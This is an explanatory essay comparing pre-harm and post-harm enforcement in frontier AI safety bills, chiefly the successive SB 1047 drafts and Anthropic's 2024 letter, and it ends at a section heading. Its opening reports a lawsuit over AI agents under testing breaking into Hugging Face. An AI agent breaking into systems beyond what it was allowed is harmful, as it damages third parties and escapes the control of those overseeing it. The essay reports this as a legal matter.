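# Enforcement Before and After Harm in Frontier AI Safety Bills

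## When the state may act against an AI developer: the basic choices

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Most of these duties are precautions, such as writing a safety plan, testing a model for dangerous abilities, and reporting serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of this kind enacted in California, New York and Illinois. Each law has to settle who enforces the duties and when, including what the state may do if a developer has neglected its safety work but nobody has been harmed.

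It is easier to decide whether a state should be able to act against an AI developer once damage has occurred. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the press release on the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If he is right, the safeguards were already inadequate before the break-in. It is harder to decide whether a state should be able to go to court at that earlier point, when there is no victim to name, and legislators have given several answers since 2024.

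Pre-harm enforcement is legal action by the state against a developer for a violation that has not yet hurt anyone. Post-harm enforcement is legal action that becomes available only after injury, loss or damage has occurred. For example, a police officer can fine a driver for speeding on an empty road even if there was no accident, but a cyclist can sue the driver for hospital bills and lost wages only after being hit.

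The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three points at which the law can step in: before an act, after the act but regardless of harm, and after harm. At the first point, the state prevents the act, as when it refuses permission to run a nuclear power plant. At the second, it can fine a hotel for opening without the required sprinklers, whether or not a fire ever breaks out. Three federal proposals of late 2026 would bring prevention to AI by giving the government power to block dangerous models, and one of them would require approval before any release of an advanced model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. State laws on frontier AI have mostly not used prevention, and the disputes over them have been about the other two points.

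### Penalties, damages and injunctions

A remedy is what a court can order against the losing side. One remedy is a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state as punishment for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. Because its purpose is to punish and deter, it does not depend on anyone having lost anything. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a $300,000 penalty for fraud that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, had imposed in its own in-house proceedings. The Court held that the accused had a right to a jury, largely because the penalty was meant to punish or deter and not solely to restore things to how they were. The Court also noted that the Commission may impose such penalties even when no investor has lost money. Fining a company for a violation that caused no financial loss is therefore ordinary practice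 in at least one heavily regulated American industry.

Damages are money paid to compensate for a loss, so courts can award them only after the loss occurs. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct, but only in a case that already concerns an injury. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a court can issue one at almost any time. It need not require any payment, but an order to withdraw its main product could cost an AI company far more than a fine.

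Who may ask for each remedy also varies. Damages normally go to the injured person, who brings the suit. Private people can also seek injunctions, as in Shavell's examples of neighbours troubled by ferocious dogs or noxious odours. States can seek injunctions too, and typically only they can seek civil penalties. For example, only the attorney general may sue for penalties under SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in 2025 (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

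It makes sense to leave pre-harm cases to a public official, because before harm occurs there is no victim with a loss to recover. Ordinary people also usually cannot get inside a nuclear plant, drug factory or restaurant kitchen to see the danger, as Shavell observes, and many could not assess it if they did. Similarly, the public sees an AI company's finished product, and perhaps a published summary of its safety tests, but cannot know whether the company left a test out.

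A single lawsuit can ask for several remedies at once. The title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the filing against OpenAI, lists most of them. (Abatement is an order to end a public nuisance.)

### Six possible triggers

A trigger is the fact that must exist before the state can use a given remedy. For frontier AI there are six main candidates, set out here by how close each one stands to a disaster:

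1. A missing or false document. The developer never published the safety plan that the law requires, or lied in it, or kept quiet about an incident it had to report.
2. Breach of the developer's own published plan. The plan exists and is honest about what the company intended, but the company did something else.
3. Safety work that a court or regulator judges inadequate, or a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The developer may have followed its plan to the letter; the complaint is that the plan was poor, or that the model is too dangerous to release whatever the plan provides.
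4. An imminent threat. Nothing has happened yet, but there is reason to think that something soon will.
5. Any actual harm, such as one injured person or one company's damaged computers.
6. A catastrophe: mass casualties, or losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

The order reflects distance from harm and only loosely follows time. For example, a model can pose an unreasonable risk from the day of its release, long before anyone notices that a report is missing.

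The triggers also differ in what the attorney general has to prove. Triggers 1 and 2 require comparing what the company did with the law or the plan. Trigger 3 requires a judgment about how much safety work is enough, in a field where experts disagree. The same difficulty arises in other kinds of safety law. Shavell notes that fire regulators require sprinklers and marked exits but do not normally regulate how much wood a hotel stores in its basement, because a sound rule about the wood is much harder to write. Trigger 4 requires a prediction. With triggers 5 and 6 the harm is visible, but the state still has to connect it to something the developer did wrong, which may be difficult if, say, a terrorist used three different models and a chemistry textbook.

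Trigger 2 holds a company to its own promises, so a company that promises little has little to breach. Trigger 3 avoids this problem but lets officials second-guess the engineers. Much of the argument over pre-harm enforcement is about which of these two problems is worse.

A legislature can attach a different remedy to each trigger. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation at triggers 1 and 2, and its penalty section does not provide for injunctions or damages. Someone injured by a California developer's model may still have a claim for damages under ordinary negligence law, which starts at trigger 5. The same company in the same state can therefore face enforcement before harm for one purpose and after harm for another. For this reason, whether a law acts before or after harm usually has to be determined separately for each remedy.

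### What SB 1047 covered and required

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, brought these choices to public attention. Both houses passed it in the last days of August 2024, and the governor then vetoed it. Its enforcement clause went through several versions in a few months, and lawmakers both borrowed from the bill and reacted against it in later laws. The outline below follows the enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

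The bill applied to covered models. A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) was covered if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June staff analysis, put the main threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence.

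The bill required developers to guard against critical harm. This covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. No version of the bill required the attorney general to wait for a critical harm before going to court.

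Before training a covered model, a developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing these risks, and had to be able to shut the model down. The protocol had to:

- set out protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation;
- identify a testing procedure for judging whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
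- state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to readily check whether the company had followed them.

The developer then had to carry out the protocol "as written", publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full one on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the attorney general. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The overriding rule was that a developer could not release a covered model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

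These duties correspond to the first three triggers: failing to publish the protocol would be trigger 1, departing from it trigger 2, and releasing a model at unreasonable risk trigger 3. A statute can impose a duty but give the state no remedy for a breach until someone is hurt, or it can allow an injunction immediately but withhold fines until then. SB 1047's main duties stayed broadly similar between versions, but the conditions on its remedies changed. The June 2024 version required harm or imminent danger for injunctions and damages but not for civil penalties. The August version instead put that condition on the largest penalties.

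The bill directed courts judging reasonable care, which matters for trigger 3, to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of other companies building similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer's failure to follow its own protocol would have been some evidence of carelessness, but not proof.

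### The case of the skipped test

A hypothetical case helps show how the legal texts differ. A developer spends $250 million on a new model, excluding labour, of which $200 million goes on computing power. Training takes more than 10^26 operations, so the model is a covered model under SB 1047. In its published protocol, the company promises to test before release whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. It releases the model without doing the test, and an employee reports this to the attorney general. No one has been hurt.

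The two cost figures are there because different versions of SB 1047 based the maximum penalty on different costs, first the cost of development excluding labour and later the cost of computing power alone. The employee is there because without one the attorney general would probably never find out. Shavell points out that witnesses usually have weaker reasons to report a violation than victims do, since they have suffered no loss and stand to recover nothing. An employee who reports a violation also risks losing their job. SB 1047 tried to make up for this by barring developers from silencing or punishing employees who went to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the bill's safety rules.

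On these facts, trigger 2 is clearly met, and triggers 5 and 6 are clearly not. Triggers 3 and 4 are arguable. The company could insist that the model is harmless, perhaps pointing to earlier models that passed the same test. The attorney general could reply that releasing it untested was itself unreasonable. Neither side knows whether the model can help anyone build a weapon, because the company never ran the test that might have shown this.

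## February to July 2024: penalties without harm, injunctions only with it

Section 22606 of SB 1047, the enforcement clause, determined what the attorney general could have done about the skipped test. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and legislators had amended it eight times by 3 July, going by the versions listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The wording of section 22606 changed a good deal in that time, but its basic arrangement stayed the same from March to July. The state could seek a fine from a developer that had hurt nobody, but a court could order the developer to delete its model only after some harm or in the face of imminent danger.

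### The April text

Under the version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a court could award any of the following:

- **Preventive relief.** This meant injunctions, restraining orders and other orders against the violator, including an order to delete the model and its weights (the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training). A court could grant it only "in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety".
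- **Other relief that the court thought appropriate.** The examples given were damages for the people affected, including punitive damages, and an order for the full shutdown of the model.
- **A civil penalty.** The ceiling was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, leaving out labour, and 30 percent for any later violation.

Harm or imminent danger was a condition only for preventive relief. Any violation could lead to a civil penalty, including failing to send the state a protocol, omitting a test or reporting an incident late. The April text also left "harm" undefined and did not require it to reach the scale of a critical harm, so one injured person or one damaged computer would arguably have been enough for an injunction.

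There is a plausible reason for treating the remedies differently. If the state is wrong about the danger, a developer fined a tenth of its costs loses some money, while one forced to delete a model loses its whole investment. But the condition covered every preventive order, including mild ones, which matters for the skipped test.

The amendments of 16 April also let the attorney general choose whether to sue. Until then, an attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law had to do so. Under the new wording, the attorney general "may bring" an action after finding a violation. Senators cut a sentence that made all defendants jointly liable for penalties, but they kept one against evasion. If a company had purposely and unreasonably arranged its affiliates to limit its liability, and the arrangement would frustrate recovery of a penalty, the court was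 to disregard the corporate boundaries and hold the affiliates jointly liable.

### The June text, and a disagreement about shutdown

By 5 June the clause before the California Legislature was more detailed. It defined harm as death or bodily harm to another human, harm to property, or theft of property, with imminent danger still an alternative. The maximum penalty was now a percentage of the cost of the computing power used in training, at average market prices for cloud computing, instead of a percentage of the whole non-labour cost of development. This lowered the maximum and made it easier to calculate, because market prices are public and a company's development accounts are not. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximum for a first violation was at least about $10 million.

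The June text also gave developers time to adjust. Courts could not award damages for violations before 1 July 2025, and could not impose civil penalties or order deletion for violations before 1 January 2026.

It is less clear whether the attorney general had to show harm or imminent danger to have a model shut down. The April and June texts both placed full shutdown under "other relief", outside that condition. Read literally, they allowed a court to order a model's shutdown, but not its deletion, without harm or imminent danger. Legislative staff described the clause differently. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March version, listed damages and shutdown together with injunctions and put all of them under the condition. The June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did the same.

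The June analysis is weak evidence on this point. Its paragraph on enforcement repeats the Senate paragraph almost word for word, including the "reasonable cause" test that senators had replaced in April and the penalty on non-labour costs that the 5 June text had just dropped. The June text itself suggests the opposite. One of its temporary protections barred courts from shutting down a model "that does not present an imminent threat to public safety" over a violation before 2026. That protection would have added very little if the general condition had already covered shutdown.

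The question hardly matters for damages, because a person without a loss has nothing to recover, but it matters a lot for shutdown, because a company loses revenue every day its main product is offline. A judge would still have had to find a shutdown order "appropriate", and might well have been reluctant to grant one where the same clause ruled out a milder injunction.

### How the state would have built a case

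To penalize a violation that has harmed no one, the state needs someone to notice it. Early drafts gave this job to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. The Division, funded partly by developer fees, would have reviewed developers' certifications, published summaries of its findings, issued guidance, and advised the attorney general on potential violations. It could not have fined anyone or gone to court itself. The attorney general could have sued without the Division's advice, but the state's lawyers would then have had little expertise to draw on.

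The evidence would have come mostly from the developers. Under the April text, a company could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training a covered model if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was one that would make a critical harm significantly easier to cause. The company had to certify its reasons to the Division under penalty of perjury. A company that made an honest mistake was protected if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties.

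A company without an exemption had to write a safety and security protocol, send the Division a copy, follow the protocol as written and test the model after training. Every year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, give the test results and assess the risk that the protocol would not be enough.

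With these documents, the attorney general could have proved a violation fairly mechanically, by comparing the protocol with what the company did. If the protocol called for a test and the records did not show one, the company had not implemented the protocol as written.

A case against the protocol itself would have been harder, because the state would have had to show that a company that kept all its promises had promised less than the law required. The April text gave the state standards for judging the protocol. The protocol had to identify specific tests, and results, that would be sufficient to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. It had to explain how the testing accounted for outside experts who might fine-tune the model to bring out a dangerous ability. It also had to meet any further criteria in the Division's guidance. Developers had to implement all "covered guidance", which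 included guidance from the Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency), and the best practices of companies with comparable models.

This would have avoided much of the argument in court about how much safety work is enough, because the attorney general could have pointed to an item in the guidance that the company had left out. It would also have given the Division a large say in who got sued, because it would have both written the criteria and advised on who had violated them.

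The Division was also to draft model jury instructions. Before 16 April, these were for lawsuits by individuals injured by a model's hazardous capability. The April amendment made them instructions for actions over violations of the developer's duties, with or without an injury, which shows how the bill's emphasis was shifting. But one of the factors listed for juries was still whether following the protocol might plausibly have avoided "a particular harm", which a jury could not use in a case without harm.

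### The case for acting early

The privacy committee's analysis took its main argument for early action from the Center for New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The Center wrote that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late" because policymaking is slower than progress in AI, nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and models spread quickly.

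These are good arguments for writing the rules early, but they do not show that penalties should come early too. A legislature can impose duties now and punish a breach only if harm follows, which is close to what Anthropic would propose later in July. The argument most relevant to enforcement is that models spread. Once outsiders have copied a model's weights, no court order can bring them back, so a remedy that starts after the harm may come too late to shut the model down. A fine cannot recall the weights either, but it would be useful for making the company run its tests before release, while the weights are still in one place.

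The committee also argued that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", because the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. If so, penalties without harm would mostly have fallen on companies that were not doing what they claimed. This is a strong defence of fining a company for skipping a test it had promised, but a weaker defence of fining it because the state considers its plan inadequate. By publishing a voluntary safety plan, a company does not agree to let officials judge its methods and fine it when they disagree.

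### The objections

The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, opened by arguing that SB 1047 required developers to decide on the exemption before training a model, even though they learn what a model can do by training it. In the Chamber's view, this catch-22 would stop companies from training frontier models.

This was an overstatement. Since 16 April the exemption had been optional, and a developer that could not claim it could still train its model under a protocol. The Chamber's reasoning applied better to another rule, which barred a company from starting to train a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. That rule did require a company to judge a model that did not exist yet, and breaking it carried a fine of up to 10 percent.

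The committee's amendments dealt with both problems by removing the exemption and the ban on starting to train. Wiener accepted them at the hearing on 18 June, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. Companies would no longer have to make an impossible prediction, but without the exemption, every company that trained a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the risks, or face penalties.

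The Chamber also complained that developers might be liable for uses of their models that they could neither foresee nor block. It wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. The committee answered part of this by narrowing "full shutdown" to training runs, models and copies or modified versions that the developer itself controls. But the complaint doesn't work as an argument against penalties without harm, because a company fined for leaving out a test is penalized for its own omission, before any user has done anything. It is a much stronger argument against damages after a catastrophe, when a jury has to divide the blame between the company that built the model and the person who misused it.

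Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, also campaigned against the bill. In early July, Wiener replied in an open letter to the firm and to Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. He rejected the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their models. The criminal liability came from perjury, which requires a deliberate lie to the state. He also pointed out that people injured by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047's safety rules.

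The text mostly supports him on perjury. The April version punished false certification and included the protection for honest mistakes about the exemption. But his reply did not address a large company's more serious worry, which was that it could be fined tens of millions of dollars after a dispute with the state over whether its testing had been good enough, even if it had not lied and no one had been injured.

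### What changed in late June and July

The privacy committee's amendments, which appeared in the 20 June text, made such a dispute less likely and harder for the state to win. They required developers to "consider" the Division's guidance rather than implement it, and removed the requirement that protocols meet the Division's own criteria. The attorney general could still have used the guidance as evidence of good practice, but departing from it would not by itself have broken the law.

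In other respects the Division gained power. It moved to the Government Operations Agency under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community. From 2027 the Division could adjust the computing threshold for covered models. From 2028 developers would need a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division before releasing a model, and releasing one without a certificate would have been about the easiest violation to prove.

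The amendments also tightened the rule against releasing dangerous models. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from release where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The committee's staff checked a dictionary and worried that "refrain" might only oblige a company to try to hold back, so the amendments replaced it with "shall not".

The committee did not change the enforcement clause. Wiener had promised to restructure it with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passed the bill on 2 July. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), which summarised the bill for clients that month, thought it could become a model for others even if California never enacted it.

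The text of 3 July kept the civil penalty in its June form, with ceilings of 10 and 30 percent of the computing cost, no liability for violations before 2026 and no requirement of harm. The restructuring mainly affected court orders. Orders to modify, shut down or delete a model were now grouped in one paragraph, and a court could make them only for a model that had caused death, injury, or damage to or theft of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. This settled the question about shutdown in the developers' favour. Without such harm or an imminent threat, the civil penalty was the state's main remaining enforcement power, and Anthropic attacked this power three weeks later.

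### The skipped test under the early drafts

The company in the hypothetical case promised a biological weapons test in its protocol, released the model without running it, and hurt nobody. Under every draft from April to July, it had failed to implement its protocol as written, and the attorney general could have sued for a penalty without showing that the model was dangerous. The company's argument that the model was harmless would have mattered to the size of the penalty, since the percentages were maximums and the court could choose a lower figure.

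Excluding labour, the company spent $250 million on development, $200 million of it on computing power. The drafts are compared below. The June and July drafts allow penalties only for violations from 2026 on.

| Version | Maximum penalty, first violation | Maximum penalty, later violation | Deletion order without harm or imminent danger | Shutdown order without harm or imminent danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
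| 16 April | $25 million | $75 million | No | Possible on a literal reading |
| 5 June | $20 million | $60 million | No | Possible on a literal reading, for violations from 2026 on |
| 3 July | $20 million | $60 million | No | No |

The state would probably have found out even without the employee. The annual certificate had to include the results of the company's testing, so the officer who signed it would have had to admit the gap or commit perjury. The June amendments shortened the wait by also requiring a certificate of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release.

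Getting the model off the market would have been much harder. The attorney general would have had to persuade a court that an untested model was an imminent threat, and the best evidence for or against that would have come from the test nobody had run. A company that had run the test, got an alarming result and released the model anyway would have been easier to stop than one that had deliberately avoided testing.

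The sensible remedy for a missing test is an order to run it, but that order is an injunction, so the drafts required the same proof of harm or imminent danger as for an order to delete the model. The attorney general could therefore have sought $25 million from a company for skipping a test without being able to count on an order to run it. The remaining pressure to run the test would have come from the higher maximum penalty for later violations, but the April and June drafts did not define when a test that was still missing became a second violation.

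## July 2024: Anthropic's case for punishing catastrophes and not plans

On 23 July 2024, three weeks after the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed SB 1047, the AI company Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, where the bill went next. Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as written, but promised to support it if legislators made every change it proposed. The main change was to remove most of the state's power to fine developers before harm occurred and instead make them liable after a catastrophe.

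Anthropic accepted the reasons for the bill. It thought AI systems were very likely to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it did not believe companies had adequate incentives to manage the danger. It also had an interest in the outcome. A duty to publish a safety plan would have added little burden, because Anthropic had already published one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the amendments it proposed, no official could have fined it for the contents of that policy.

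### The argument for liability

Anthropic first argued that penalties where no harm has occurred might make sense in a mature industry with known best practices, but that people in AI safety were still doing the original research to find out what the best practices were. It cited its own policy as evidence. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting and refining the text, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

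Anthropic, which described safety plans as "wet clay", therefore saw a substantial risk that the bill and the state agencies would "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe. If the state enforced the wrong standard, companies would spend money on useless precautions, and the whole industry might settle into poor practices that were hard to change later.

Developers have specialised knowledge of their own models and see how those models behave, while the staff of the Frontier Model Division would have had no first-hand experience building such systems. Anthropic also worried that an office with a broad and vague mandate might follow a political agenda.

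Anthropic therefore proposed that each developer write its own plan, publish it and revise it as it learned. The state would not decide the plan's contents. But if a catastrophe happened and the plan had fallen short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to it, the developer would share the liability. This would apply even if someone else, such as a terrorist using the model, had partly caused the catastrophe.

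Anthropic defended that last point by comparing AI models to laptops. It argued that when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts are right not to blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. AI developers, however, can in principle train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought they should have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

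Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill from the start, used a similar comparison to argue the opposite. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagined a 1980s law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. He was sure that the industry would have turned out worse. The disagreement is partly about whether developers can prevent misuse. Ball pointed out that anyone can currently subvert the protections on an openly released model, which is a problem for Anthropic's comparison. But the duty Anthropic described starts with investigation, and a developer that cannot make a model refuse can still find out what the model can do before releasing it openly.

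Anthropic hoped that its approach would also appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could ignore dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". This is the weakest passage in the letter, because a developer that wrongly dismisses the risk of a biological weapon may lose its business, but most of the peril is to other people. Sincere disbelief should not exempt a developer from safety rules, just as drivers who believe they can speed safely must still obey speed limits.

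### What the state could still have done before harm

Anthropic did not ask legislators to abolish pre-harm enforcement. It asked them to limit it to three situations:

- a company failed to develop, publish or implement a safety and security protocol, the content of which would be up to the company;
- a company made materially false statements about its protocol;
- there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

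The state could still have acted against a developer for having no plan, lying about its plan or breaking it, but not for having a poor plan.

Anthropic was inconsistent about whether a company could be penalised for breaking its plan. Earlier in the letter, it summarised its proposal as limiting pre-harm enforcement to "honesty and transparency", which meant requiring companies to publish their plans and not misrepresent whether they followed them. On that wording, a company that openly admitted to ignoring its plan might have escaped a penalty. Under the list above, the same company would have broken the law. The list is the better guide because it comes from the detailed changes that Anthropic wanted in the bill.

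Supporters of the bill also described Anthropic's request loosely. *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, summarised the request as removing civil penalties unless a violation resulted in harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Legislators adopted that rule in August, but Anthropic had asked for less, because its list still allowed the state to act against a company that broke its own plan and harmed nobody.

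Several of Anthropic's other requests would have affected how the state enforced what remained of the bill. It wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, which would no longer have had standards to define. It also wanted to replace deletion of a model with "full securing", in which the developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies and keep those under high security. This was sensible because a court that had misjudged the danger could undo the order.

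The other requests would have left the state with less evidence. Developers would have published a redacted protocol and kept a copy for five years, instead of filing it and various other documents with the Division. They would have had 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours. Anthropic argued that the shorter deadline would distract people responding to the incident. The law would have protected whistleblowers who reported false statements or breaches of the company's plan, but not an employee who believed that a model was dangerous even though the company had followed its plan.

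Anthropic also wanted to lower the bill's expectations for precise and reproducible testing procedures, because a company cannot describe every test before a training run that may last months. This is a good reason not to require the details before training, but a poor one for leaving them vague at release. The August amendments moved the requirement to release, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Precision matters for enforcement because it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise. A plan to "test appropriately for biological risks" would have led to the court arguments about adequacy that Anthropic wanted to avoid.

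### Was the science too young?

Many of the bill's opponents agreed that there were no settled safety standards to enforce. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers lacked the standardized evaluations needed to establish with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Ball complained that the bill mandated standards that "simply do not exist". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that without standard metrics both auditors and the companies they audited would struggle. The firm had a financial interest, with investments in nearly 100 AI development companies, but Lofgren and Anthropic agreed with it on this point.

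Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. But Anthropic thought the danger was close, so it needed another way to make companies careful, and chose liability.

Supporters replied that the science was good enough to get started. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that waiting for perfect information before reducing a risk "simply does not hold water". Many leading companies had already agreed to test their models in voluntary commitments to the White House. Gandhi also denied that the bill bound developers to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and said the institute had published detailed recommendations in July. He was right about the text, which since June had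 only told developers to "consider" guidance, but the institute's July document was still a draft.

Some people inside the companies agreed with the supporters. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that in September a group of them signed a statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harms. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI. Their opinion is good evidence that developers could run such tests, but a court hearing a case about a poor plan would still have had to decide which results should count as a pass.

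Anthropic had a point on that question, although "prescriptive" was a loose description of the July text. Developers would have written their own protocols, but a protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and the attorney general could have argued in court that it did not. There was no accepted way to measure assurance, so a company could not have known beforehand whether its plan was good enough. A fine of $20 million or more would have been harsh for a company in that position.

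But judging plans is hardest when officials prefer one serious testing method to another. They don't need original research to see that a plan for a very powerful model is deficient if it contains no biological testing. Legislators could have let the state challenge only grossly inadequate plans, much as courts already distinguish gross negligence from ordinary carelessness. Officials might have tried to stretch the word "grossly", and companies would certainly have fought over it. Still, that limit would have answered most of Anthropic's objection while letting the state act against the worst plans. Anthropic instead proposed leaving the content of every plan to its developer.

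Anthropic's evidence for leaving companies to their own plans was thin. It reported that it had applied its policy to two major product launches and found the policy effective and a reasonable burden. The launches could show that the burden was bearable, but very little about whether the policy prevents catastrophes, since Anthropic also wrote that current systems were in most cases not yet capable of causing one.

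In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, written on 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" and warned against striking out its basic measures. They also wrote that aircraft and medicines had become remarkably safe through deliberate effort by industry and governments. They did not mention Anthropic, but if they were right about aircraft, regulation helped to produce the kind of industry maturity that Anthropic wanted to see before the state enforced standards.

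### Who would judge the plan after a catastrophe

Under Anthropic's proposal, a court would still have had to judge a developer's plan after a catastrophe, by asking whether it fell short of "best practices or relevant standards". Anthropic said those standards did not yet exist. Judges and juries know less about AI than a specialist office would, and they would have relied on experts hired by the two sides.

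A court has some advantages. It knows what went wrong, so it can ask a narrower question, such as whether a reasonable developer would have tested for the ability that the attacker used. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies published and compared their plans, which would also help a court judge what was reasonable. And a company cannot lobby a jury as it can lobby an agency. The disadvantage is hindsight, because after thousands of deaths almost any plan that failed to prevent them will look careless.

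Ball found Anthropic's letter sensible. He read it as making liability depend mostly on the safety plan, so that a developer would be liable if its plan was weaker than those of its peers, though he acknowledged that others disputed this reading. The August text made the plan one of several considerations, and he feared that this would in practice mean strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Anthropic's letter gives some support to each reading. In its summary, a developer is liable if a defective plan contributes to a catastrophe, but in its detailed changes the quality of the plan is only "a factor" in judging reasonable care.

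In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argued for the strict liability that Ball feared, saying that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harms those models cause. His rule would address the objection about expertise better than Anthropic's, because a court would not need to assess the developer's plan. But a developer that took every reasonable precaution would also have to pay for the harm its model caused.

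### Harms that a court cannot repair

A system that acts only after a catastrophe cannot compensate victims who are unable to sue or to collect a judgment. Weil acknowledged this in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an April interview in which he called such harms "practically non-compensable". Human extinction is the extreme example. Whether the threat of liability can still deter a company in such cases is a separate question.

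The power to challenge a weak plan was the bill's main way of forcing a company to do better before any harm occurred. Without it, the state could not have objected to a plan that promised almost nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who supported the bill, joked in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) that Meta might submit a protocol consisting of a promise to laugh at safety. He observed that this would meet the bill's definition of a protocol but fail its detailed requirements elsewhere. Anthropic proposed that the state should not enforce any such requirements, so the joke protocol would arguably have been lawful until a disaster occurred.

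A plan that weak would have been embarrassing, and Anthropic was counting partly on publicity. Mowshowitz also hoped that outsiders would read the plans, find their faults and pressure the companies. But when the legislature changed the bill in August to hold back serious fines until after large harms, he found it "rather scary". Public criticism works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, which are probably not the ones with the worst plans.

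The argument for penalizing broken plans is stronger, because companies do break them. On 22 August, former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to the governor in support of the bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 prematurely in India, in violation of its internal safety procedures. They listed this among several incidents that they believed had caused no catastrophe only because truly dangerous systems did not exist yet. A law that punishes only harm would not penalize such a breach. Anthropic's list would have covered it if the procedure had been part of a published protocol for a covered model. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, without saying which, but praised the company for raising specific concerns when OpenAI had simply opposed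 the bill.

### The letter of 21 August

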